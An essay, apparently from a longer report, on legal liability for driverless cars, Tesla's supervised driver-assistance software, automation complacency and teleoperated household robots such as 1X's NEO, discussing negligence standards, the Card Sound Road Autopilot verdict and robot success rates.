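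Human drivers also pass school buses and enter roadworks, but they tend to do so one at a time. Suppose ten cars approach each of 100 roadworks sites. If each human driver has an independent 1% chance of entering by mistake, about ten cars will enter, usually at ten different sites. If a fleet's software instead misreads one of the 100 sites, ten cars will also enter, but all at that site. The average error rate is the same, but the crew there is in much more danger. Real fleets fall somewhere in between, since each car arrives in different traffic. The seven cars on a single day in May look closer to the case of a shared software fault.

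Waymo's defenders could reply that only the total number of injuries matters. If the ban pushes passengers into cars with human drivers, and those drivers crash more often, the ban may cause more injuries than it prevents. There is strong evidence for this argument on city streets, where California has let the cars keep driving, but nobody has published a comparable safety record for freeways.

Even a good freeway record would not excuse the fault, because Waymo can keep the software that avoids crashes at intersections and also keep its cars away from road crews, if necessary by staying off freeways. The safety of passengers in Phoenix also does not justify the risk to a worker in Burlingame who isn't using the service. Waymo seems to have accepted some of this reasoning in the school-bus case, when its safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still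 decided on a recall.

### A careful driver, a good computer or a better design

Negligence also depends on the particular mistake. A driver with a clean thirty-year record is still liable for hitting someone while reading a text message. It is less obvious whom a court should compare a driverless car with, and a crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how much the choice matters.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board both opened investigations, according to Claims Journal. Waymo wrote in a blog post that the child had run into the road from behind a tall SUV, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The child had minor injuries. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA noted that it was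 drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

A court could ask what a reasonable driver would have done, meaning a careful driver rather than an average one. Waymo's crash statistics do not settle that question, because they compare its cars with human averages that include people who were drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. If Waymo's model is right, the car braked better than any careful person could have. Its speed before braking is more open to question. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance covered, so a car travelling at √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph, would have stopped short of the child if it had started braking at the same point and just as hard. A careful driver who saw children and double-parked cars outside a school might well have been going slower than that.

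The reasonable-driver test is cheap to apply because the child's lawyers would need the video and the speed data, but no expert on neural networks. However, it may set too low a standard for a machine. Suppose a software error had delayed the brakes, so that the car hit the child at 14 mph when it could have slowed to 6. The car would still have done as well as an attentive human, and Waymo could argue that nobody had been careless.

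In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), the legal scholar Ryan Abbott argues that if a supplier can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge what the machine did under negligence rather than apply strict liability to the product. He worries that the law may otherwise discourage the safer option. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people, 20 of them through carelessness, while machines doing the same driving injure 30. Under strict liability, the machines' supplier might have to compensate all 30, but the human drivers would have to compensate only 20. Abbott also argues that once computers are safer than people, courts should measure human drivers against a "reasonable computer".

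Courts could also hold the machines to that standard. In the Santa Monica case, they would ask how another good driving system would have approached the school, and Waymo could no longer defend itself with the 14 mph figure for a human. But they would have to decide whether "reasonable" meant the average system, the usual one or the safest. Nobody can calculate the average while Waymo's rivals keep their mileage private. If courts chose the safest and Waymo's system already is, they would be comparing it with itself.

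Abbott's proposal also has a drawback for victims. The child's family would have to show that the car drove unreasonably. The rule encourages safer cars in general, but that is little comfort to someone with a hospital bill.

In a product-defect claim, the family might argue that Waymo should have limited its cars to 12 mph outside schools at drop-off time. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 decision of California's highest court, if a claimant shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Waymo could answer that slow cars cause other crashes, and could test this in its simulator. Its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be less useful as a defence, since cars with the lower speed limit would presumably keep nearly all of that benefit.

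California courts also allow juries in strict liability cases to hear about improvements a manufacturer made after the accident. Waymo changes its software after each cluster of incidents, so a claimant could use the next release as evidence that a better design was possible. Courts have long applied strict liability to rented goods and to injured bystanders, so Waymo may well fail if it argues that it is exempt because it sells rides rather than cars.

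I think the defect test suits the roadworks and school-bus faults best, because the mistake is in a design that thousands of cars share. For a single collision, the reasonable-driver test will often be enough, and it spares an injured person the expense of arguing about software.

### Tickets and court cases

Police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car in September 2025 after it made an illegal U-turn. They did not issue a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Assembly Bill 1777, a state law that took effect in July 2026, now lets police cite the company that owns the car, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

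The citation is formally a notice of noncompliance, and Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* says it is meant to make it easier to see how well driverless fleets obey traffic law. The bill sets no fine for a notice, and a company has no driving licence to lose, so the more serious threat is that the DMV will restrict its permit, as it did in November. Texas took a more direct approach in 2017 by making the owner of an automated driving system the operator under traffic law.

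California's new rules also give emergency officials some control over the cars, which passengers cannot steer. Companies must answer officials' calls within 30 seconds. Officials can also electronically declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave or avoid it. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, a company whose cars ignore such an order may have its permit restricted or suspended.

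Courts have so far given little guidance on the standard of care. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Waymo's taxis have no safety driver. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a San Francisco pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise later agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000, but the charge covered only its false report to federal investigators about the crash, not the car's driving.

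A court came closer to deciding the standard of care in *Nilsson v. General Motors* (2018). A motorcyclist sued over a collision with a Cruise test car and argued that the car itself had driven negligently. General Motors accepted in its written answer that the car had to use reasonable care. The two sides then settled, so no judge ruled on what reasonable care means for a car.

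## Tesla's supervised self-driving and the owner who must answer for it

Tesla sells private owners software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and sets the speed on city streets and freeways. Tesla writes the software and collects data from the cars, but the person behind the wheel is legally the driver throughout. Waymo's passengers, by contrast, cannot drive its cars and are not expected to answer for a crash. FSD is Level 2 on the SAE scale, as is Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler package of lane-centring and adaptive cruise control.

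The owner can in principle take over at any moment, but cannot rewrite the software or predict which junction it will misjudge. Supervision therefore works only if an ordinary person can watch a car drive well for hours and still catch the rare mistake.

### How much of the driving the car does

The figure in TechSpot's headline, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), comes from one man. Rohullah Hashimi, a full-time Uber driver, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that he relied on the system about 95% of the time. This was his own estimate, and it referred to time rather than trips. A professional driver who demonstrates his new car to a newspaper is also probably not a typical owner.

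More is known about what Hashimi's car can do than about his own habits. On a trip through San Francisco, it drove along neighbourhood streets, passed a construction zone, climbed Twin Peaks and parked. His score in Uber's app, which tracks braking and acceleration, among other things, rose from 70% to 98% with the car doing the driving. But the score reflects how smoothly a car drives, so a high one doesn't rule out rare software errors such as missing a red light.

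Tesla was rolling out a new version of FSD in November 2026. It still cautions in its guidance that none of its features can replace an attentive person at the wheel, according to *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Tesla added "Supervised" to the product's name only after California regulators accused it of misleading buyers. By contrast, a Tesla advertising video from July shows a 93-year-old woman in San Diego using FSD to run errands and visit her family.

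Tesla also now uses a cabin camera to check that owners are watching the road, where older versions required a periodic tug on the steering wheel. Sherman (2025) reported in *Is texting behind the wheel of a self-driving Tesla crazy?* that in December 2025 Tesla was relaxing its limits on texting while FSD drives. Michael Brooks, who runs the Center for Auto Safety, objected that Tesla was in effect allowing its drivers to break the law. Texting at the wheel remains illegal in California even when FSD is driving.

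Owners can change how the car behaves in one way, by choosing among five driving profiles that range from "sloth" to "Mad Max". Tesla decides what each profile does, but an owner who picks the most aggressive one will find it harder to deny responsibility for the result.

FSD's safety is difficult to judge. Tesla has repeatedly described FSD as far safer than human driving. In a June 2026 letter to the regulator NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind those claims weak and misleading. Even a flawless analysis would be limited, because FSD's crash rate, unlike Waymo's, reflects the software and a supervising human together. When an owner grabs the wheel and prevents a collision, the software's mistake does not appear in the crash statistics.

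### Why supervision gets worse as the car gets better

Suppose an early version of a driving system makes one dangerous mistake every 10 miles, and the driver, who has learned to distrust it, corrects 99% of them. Over 10,000 miles, the system makes 1,000 mistakes and 10 go uncorrected. A later version makes one mistake every 1,000 miles, but its driver has relaxed and catches only half, so 5 of the 10 mistakes over the same distance go uncorrected. The software makes one-hundredth as many mistakes, but the car is only twice as safe. If the driver stops watching altogether, all 10 mistakes go uncorrected, the same number as with the early version.

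These numbers are invented, but psychologists have known about the effect for decades. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the job of monitoring, which they do badly, and takes away the practice they would need in an emergency.

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who had to supervise highly reliable automation. After about 30 minutes without incident, the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Reminders kept the drivers' hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it, despite explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise.

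People on a test track may assume that the organisers won't let them hit anything, so the crash rate on a public road could be lower. Still, the result shows a limit of Tesla's cabin camera. It can check where a driver is looking, but the drivers who crashed were looking in the right place and had apparently come to expect the car to deal with whatever was there.

Taking over also takes time. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds when given something to read. At that speed, a car travels roughly 143 metres in 4.6 seconds and 190 metres in 6.1 seconds. The requests were not urgent, and the drivers would probably have been quicker in an emergency. But the simulator prompted them to take over, while a Level 2 driver often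 has to notice the problem without any prompt.

Osmonbekov describes an NHTSA investigation of FSD that began with six reports of cars running red lights with the system on and colliding with other vehicles. Investigators will look at whether drivers had any warning, or enough time to respond.

The owners who want the software most may also be the worst at supervising it. Researchers at the University of Iowa found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals, possibly because of poorer eyesight or slower reactions. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that people who rely on FSD because of such limitations are poor backups for it. White has a professional interest in suing carmakers, but his reasoning seems sound.

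### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applies the idea to a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who were used to monitoring it, suddenly had to fly by hand.

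Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a person who receives most of the blame despite having limited control, so it excludes someone who had plenty of control and was careless, no matter how strongly a company blames them.

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the 2018 Tempe crash, partly fits the description. Uber had hired her to watch the road in a test car that it owned and had programmed. It had disabled the car's emergency braking, and the car gave her no alert. Chesterman notes that the software classed Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian the car hit, first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2019 final report that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which at 40 mph is about 100 metres away. The software never identified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed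 for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing safety risks poorly, supervising its drivers too little and not doing enough to prevent automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the crew in each test car from two people to one.

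Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The Yavapai County Attorney reviewed the case and, in March 2019, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. According to Chesterman, its test cars returned to the road after eight months, but they drove no faster than 25 mph and never at night or in wet weather.

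Vasquez was partly to blame. Her only job was to watch the road, and if she had, she would have had a good chance of stopping in time. But Uber made her more likely to stop watching by giving her a long, monotonous task to do alone, and it made a death more likely if she did. No court ever judged those decisions. Prosecutors may have found it easier to prove what Vasquez did that night than to attribute a crime to a series of engineering choices.

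### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee had far more control over his Tesla than Vasquez had over Uber's car. He bought a Model S with Autopilot in early 2019, partly for the 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April that year he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a rural two-lane road with almost no lighting. Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the facts both sides agreed on before trial.

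Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on roads of this kind. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph, but the automatic steering stayed on. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display showed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car drove past a stop sign, through a T-junction and into the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

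McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, which at 62 mph is 11 seconds of driving.

The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian. The car gave no audible warning and did not brake, although its collision warning and emergency braking could both work at up to 90 mph. Autopilot switched off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 46 metres away. The driver was groping on the floor for his phone, so he could hardly have seen the alert, and he could not have stopped within that distance if he had.

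Tesla also had records of how McGee used Autopilot, which locked out drivers who ignored its attention warnings. In three months of ownership, McGee had 23 of these "strikeouts". He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. He had already struck out once on the trip that ended in the crash.

### What each side blamed

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, claiming that its design and warnings were defective. They argued that manufacturers must guard against carelessness they can foresee, not that Autopilot had steered badly. They said Tesla should have used geofencing to confine Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane.

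The argument about roads was good. Tesla's manual described the steering feature as intended only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let owners turn it on elsewhere. After a fatal crash in 2016, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla could hardly claim that the car couldn't tell roads apart, since the car already applied a lower speed limit off the highway.

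The driver-monitoring case against Tesla rested on McGee's history of inattention. Alan Moore, an engineering expert for the victims, thought Tesla could have prevented the crash by disabling automatic steering for a week after three forced disengagements. Unlike an ordinary carmaker, which knows only that some customers will be careless, Tesla knew that McGee had been inattentive 23 times, and it could have restricted his use of Autopilot through software.

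Tesla replied that McGee alone caused the crash. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that he had ignored or overridden every safety feature, and that no vehicle on sale in 2019 would have stopped when the driver was telling it to go. Its expert tried to show the second point by driving other cars at a parked Tahoe in the dark. The test cars had their driver-assistance systems off, which matched Tesla's account of what McGee had done but not the victims' account. Judge Bloom allowed the night-time tests and left the jury to decide which systems had been active in McGee's car.

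Causation was the weakest part of the case against Tesla. People drop phones in ordinary cars, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Moore conceded that McGee might have crashed anyway. The other expert, Mary Cummings, believed that Autopilot had made McGee complacent, but she had no study showing that it makes people more likely to reach for things they drop. McGee testified that he understood he was responsible for driving and that the car would not stop at signs, but he thought it would avoid hitting a parked car.

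Tesla's point about other manufacturers was also narrower than it sounded. The company said the experts had identified no 2019 car with all the features they wanted. But Cadillac's Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, already had two of them: a camera that watched the driver and a restriction to mapped highways.

### The verdict in numbers

On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that an earlier jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. The identity of the victims may have mattered, because Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside a parked car and had never bought a Tesla or clicked through its warnings.

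Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation. The jury then added punitive damages, which are meant to punish, against Tesla alone.

| | Full loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | $59.0 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70.0 million | $23.1 million |
| Total compensation | $129.0 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | | $200.0 million |
| Total against Tesla | | $242.6 million |

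The other 67% of the compensation, about $86.4 million, was McGee's share. He had settled with the victims before trial, so they get whatever he paid in that settlement instead. Few private motorists could pay $86.4 million. Dividing compensation by fault is fair to Tesla, but it can leave victims without full compensation whenever a jury places most of the fault on an individual.

McGee bore twice as much of the responsibility as Tesla, but because of punitive damages, the jury ordered Tesla to pay almost three times McGee's share of the damages. Tesla could have avoided the verdict by accepting the victims' offer to settle for $60 million, but Fortune (2025) reports that it refused.

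### The appeal

Tesla asked Judge Bloom to overturn the verdict. She refused in a ruling made public on 20 February 2026, holding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, as Insurance Journal reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

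The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports Tesla. Its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding several more, and that manufacturers will respond by offering none. The Chamber also warns that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

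The trade-off is real for emergency braking, but much less so for geofencing or a lockout, which would only have made McGee steer for himself. Automatic steering may not be mainly a safety feature. Speaking to the *Chronicle*, Scott Moura of the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether all this automation is for safety or for convenience. If people buy it mostly for convenience, a ruling that discourages it on unlit country roads causes fewer deaths than the Chamber suggests.

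Tesla has a better argument against the punitive damages. Florida law reserves them for conduct comparable to manslaughter, and in *Tesla v. Banner* (2025) a state appeals court rejected them in another Autopilot case. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contends that the facts were materially similar and that a manufacturer that met industry standards and kept improving its warnings cannot have been so reckless. The victims' best answer is probably the record of McGee's strikeouts, because a company that logs repeated misuse and leaves the feature on looks worse than one that fails to foresee the misuse. Adam Boumel, a lawyer for the victims, said after the February ruling that Tesla had put Autopilot on the road before it was safe.

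The two sides also disagree about how to calculate Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is generally three times the compensation. The cap is $387 million if it is based on the full $129 million in compensation, which puts the award well within it, but about $128 million if it is based only on Tesla's $42.6 million share. A pre-trial agreement between the parties raises the same dispute, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025). Tesla and the Washington Legal Foundation argue that the US Constitution sets a lower limit here, equal to Tesla's share of the compensation.

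| Possible result | Tesla pays |
|---|---|
| The court upholds the whole award | $242.6 million |
| It caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $170.3 million |
| It limits punitive damages to the size of Tesla's share | $85.1 million |
| It removes punitive damages | $42.6 million |
| It finds that Tesla was not liable | Nothing |

The court could also order a new trial. Tesla had separately asked Judge Bloom to reduce the compensation, partly because the jury valued Angulo's loss at $70 million, more than the $54 million his side had requested.

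Florida's attorney general has also asked the court to overturn the verdict, with support from Alabama and Georgia. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* adds that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can refile it. Tesla has kept other cases away from juries, and in September 2026 it settled another suit over an Autopilot death, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

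### Who holds the crash data

The victims could prove what McGee's car had detected only because they obtained its data, which took years. Electrek (2025) reports from the trial transcripts that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla within about three minutes of the crash, but Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the key data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working for the victims recovered the data from a chip in the car. Tesla then said in court that the data had been on its servers.

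Electrek calls this a cover-up. Tesla says that Judge Bloom rejected the claim that it had withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and that she found no harm to the victims' case. Electrek's later article says that the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for withholding crash data. Electrek may have confused two cases, since Bolado (2025), in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case*, reports that a Florida state judge penalised Tesla that month over vehicle-testing documents in another fatal-crash suit. Even if a manufacturer loses track of its data by honest mistake, a future victim's family may never learn that the data exists unless they have a skilled hacker.

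Manufacturers also control much of what the public learns about crashes. In March 2026 a Tesla turning left in Batavia, Illinois, hit an oncoming pickup truck, and a passenger in the Tesla, Maggie Espinosa, died. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, found Tesla's report to NHTSA. Tesla confirmed in the report that driver assistance was on and that it had video of the crash, but redacted its description of what happened, the software version, and whether the system was designed for that road. Without the version, nobody outside the company can rerun the software that made the turn.

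The same records can clear a manufacturer. After a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the automation, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That finding is much more convincing from independent investigators than it would be from Tesla.

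Cabin cameras add to this imbalance. In a dispute over whether an owner was paying attention, the best evidence may be footage or logs that Tesla controls, and an owner who was watching the road would need that evidence most.

### Matching blame to control

McGee does not fit Elish's description well. He chose to speed, and he had 11 seconds in which a glance at the road would have been enough. Even the victims' side agreed that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the final five seconds. Over the previous three months, though, Tesla decided where Autopilot would work and how easily a driver could escape a lockout, and McGee could change neither. Giving him two-thirds of the responsibility and Tesla one-third reasonably weighs the final seconds against those months, though nobody could derive the exact figures.

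Uber had more control than Tesla did. It owned the Tempe car, employed the driver and turned off the emergency braking. If punishment followed control, Uber would have been at greater risk than Tesla, but only its employee was convicted. The two cases are not fully comparable, because the Tempe crash led to a criminal case and the Key Largo crash to a civil one. A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentages, while a criminal court must either convict a defendant or not. If Herzberg's family had gone to trial, they could have held Uber liable for Vasquez's carelessness, since she was an employee doing her job, and could also have challenged the company's own decisions. Because they settled, no jury heard either claim.

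Neither case involved a person who was supervising properly. But an owner with both hands on the wheel and both eyes on the road, like the 21 drivers on Volvo's test track, could see a stationary car, expect FSD to stop and realise a second too late that it won't. That owner would still legally be the driver. Britain's new protection for users of self-driving cars would not help, because it does not cover systems that a person must supervise. A victim's lawyer could argue that Tesla should have foreseen this sort of mistake, but the owner would have to explain why they did nothing while looking straight at the car ahead.

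## Robots bought by households and small businesses

Someone who buys a household robot needs no licence and may be at work while it runs, whereas a Tesla owner has passed a driving test and sits inside the car. On its *NEO* product page, the California company 1X invites buyers of the humanoid to list chores, pick a time and come back to a cleaner home.

A household or small business that buys a robot decides which chores it does and where. Other people determine how it does them, and one of them may steer it remotely during the harder chores.

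### NEO and the people who steer it

1X's humanoid household robot NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and has a soft body that motors move using artificial tendons. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment, according to Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports 10,000 bookings in the first five days. But a booking required only a refundable $200 deposit, and in April 2026 1X was sending new robots to its own staff first for testing. The first deliveries to private customers were planned for the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

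1X says that NEO works autonomously by default. If it has not learned a chore, the owner can book a 1X "Expert", who guides the robot remotely while it gathers experience. Early demonstrations relied heavily on such help. According to Fortune (2025), NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when the *Wall Street Journal* tested it. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described a robot that works under an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

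Other household humanoids are at a similar stage. *Present-Day Developments* (De La Cruz, 2026) reports that a San Francisco woman who hired Tau Robotics' $30-an-hour cleaning robot thought it did a solid job, but a person was steering it remotely. In China, GigaAI has put its first 100 SeeLight S1 robots into household testing. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes one serving bread and microwaved chicken in just under eight minutes, though in a model apartment.

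### From a spoken order to a movement

Ace and the racing drones each learned one sport. A household robot needs a policy that also takes an order as an input, and many developers now use a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) describes such a model as a probability distribution over movements:

p(Aₜ | oₜ), where Aₜ = [aₜ, aₜ₊₁, … aₜ₊ₘ]

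Here oₜ is the information the robot has at time *t*: one or more camera images, the order it was given in words, and the positions of its joints and hands. Aₜ is a short sequence of movements to carry out next.

Suppose an owner says, "Put the mug in the sink." Speech software turns the sentence into text. The robot's model converts the text and camera images into tokens, the small units that chatbots also use, and predicts movements much as a chatbot predicts words. Some models first choose a smaller step in words, such as "pick up the mug". The motors carry out the predicted movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the model predicts again. Developers usually start with a network trained on text and pictures from the web, which already connects the word "mug" with what a mug looks like. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, many of them steered by people, so that it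 also connects images and instructions with movements.

ChoZan's *NEO Home Robot* says that NEO's model, Redwood, has 160 million parameters, about 35 times as many as Ace's policy, and runs on the robot about five times a second. At its normal walking speed of 1.4 metres a second, NEO covers about 28 centimetres between predictions.

Language makes these robots more flexible. Panichella, who tests drones at the University of Bern, says an industrial robot's system often crashes when the robot meets an obstacle nobody programmed it for. He expects models that combine vision and language to handle such obstacles better, but thinks the approach is still at an early stage.

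### Why nobody has tested every order

An owner who used only 20 verbs, 200 objects and 20 places could give 80,000 different orders. Ten one-minute trials of each would take about 18 months without a break, and would cover only one home with one arrangement of furniture. Many of the orders would be nonsense, such as folding the kettle in the bath, but a child might well give them.

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, explain why simulated scenarios do not fully solve this problem. Designers can prepare for a risk if they know roughly how likely it is. With a general-purpose robot that keeps learning, they do not know what people will use it for, what it will learn or how probable each scenario is. 1X nevertheless said in January 2026 that NEO could turn any request into a new ability, even with unfamiliar objects.

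A manufacturer can limit the danger without testing every order an owner might give, just as Sony AI limited Ace's arm without predicting its strokes. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, says that NEO cannot pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. If this limit depends on recognising objects, it fails whenever the robot mistakes a hot pan for a cold one. The limit also doesn't stop the robot from knocking someone over with its body.

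### How often the robots succeed

*π0.5*, a 2025 paper by Black, Brown and colleagues, reports tests of a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence in homes that were not in its training data. The model cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in jobs that took 10 to 15 minutes, which no learned system of its kind had done before. Physical Intelligence calls the model "far from perfect" and says it does not always succeed on the first try.

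Robots succeed more often at narrower jobs. In *Robot Utility Models* (2024), Haritheja Etukuru and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five simple tasks, such as opening a drawer or picking up a paper bag. The robots succeeded about 90% of the time in unfamiliar places, with a second AI model checking the result and triggering another attempt after a failure.

Most other published rates come from laboratories and simulators. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tests a model called VLAct on real robot arms, with ten attempts at each task. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) uses a real robot and includes tasks that differ from those in training. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tests the model π0.5 on simulated tasks, some of which were not in its training.

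| Test | Robot | What was new to the model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAct, short one-armed tasks | Real | Little, since the tasks resembled its training | 92.5% |
| VLAct, long tasks | Real | The objects | 82.5%, with credit for each completed step |
| VLA-REPLICA, eight tasks | Real | The task conditions | 27% |
| π0.5 in *Embodied Interpretability* | Simulated | The tasks | 24% |

The VLA-REPLICA robot put bread on a plate in 11 of 15 attempts. On the four tasks that involved a number, such as pressing a button a given number of times, it succeeded in 6 of 60 attempts. An owner would probably not expect a robot that can follow the instruction "press the button" to fail at "press the button three times".

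Whole chores are harder still. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* examines the winner of a 2025 contest with 50 simulated household tasks. So few attempts succeeded completely that the paper relies mainly on a score that gives credit for partial completion. The winning team reported 26% by that measure, partly because each added step is another chance to fail. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes will finish a ten-step chore about 60% of the time and a twenty-step chore about 36% of the time.

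Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a newer model that does better on some work and can combine skills from different tasks, for example to use an unfamiliar kitchen appliance. The model folded T-shirts with an industrial robot for which the company had no folding data, succeeding 80% of the time according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. The company says this matches experienced human operators on their first try with the same robot. But those operators were controlling unfamiliar mechanical arms. Most adults can fold a T-shirt every time with their own hands, so these robots are far from superhuman at housework.

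If a robot fails at one job in four, its owner will find it hard to defend in law a decision to leave it alone with a toddler.

### What the owner controls

| Decision about NEO | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which chores it does, when and in which rooms | The owner |
| Whether a remote operator may take over | The owner |
| Who the operator is and what training they get | 1X |
| How the robot moves when it works alone | 1X, through the model it trains |
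| What the next software version changes | 1X |

The owner's powers in the first two rows depend partly on 1X's assurances. Particle.news's *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions* reports that 1X says operators need the owner's approval, see people only as blurs and must respect no-go zones set in the app. Owners can also steer NEO themselves with a phone and a headset, which gives them almost as much direct control over its movements as a driver has over a car.

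Someone who pays monthly for 1X's NEO robot has less control over it than a buyer. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) describe the monthly plan as a subscription "to use the Robot", so 1X presumably still owns the robot and the subscriber only operates it. Even buyers may not resell NEO, and they may use it only at home, so a café could not buy one to clear tables.

The same terms disclaim any warranty that the robot will match its published specifications and cap 1X's liability at the deposit "to the maximum extent legally permitted". They govern the pre-order, and buyers see separate terms of sale when they pay. A similar cap in those terms would probably not protect 1X from an injury claim. American sales law presumes that limiting compensation for personal injuries from consumer goods is unfair, and an injured visitor would not have agreed to any terms.

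Businesses get stricter instructions. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale*, customers who use AI inspection software on Spot, a four-legged robot, should independently verify the software's output before acting on it. Owners should also check the weather and adjust the robot's schedule if needed. A shop with three employees may have nobody qualified to do these jobs, which a chemical plant can give to an engineer.

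The stop button is the owner's most direct form of control, but using it on a robot with legs can cause another accident. In the manual for one of its humanoids, the Chinese manufacturer UBTECH tells people to keep clear of the moving arms and legs. If the robot goes out of control, UBTECH tells them to press a key on the remote control that stiffens its joints. If that fails, they are told to cut the power with a button on the robot's back, which requires them to go near the arms and legs.

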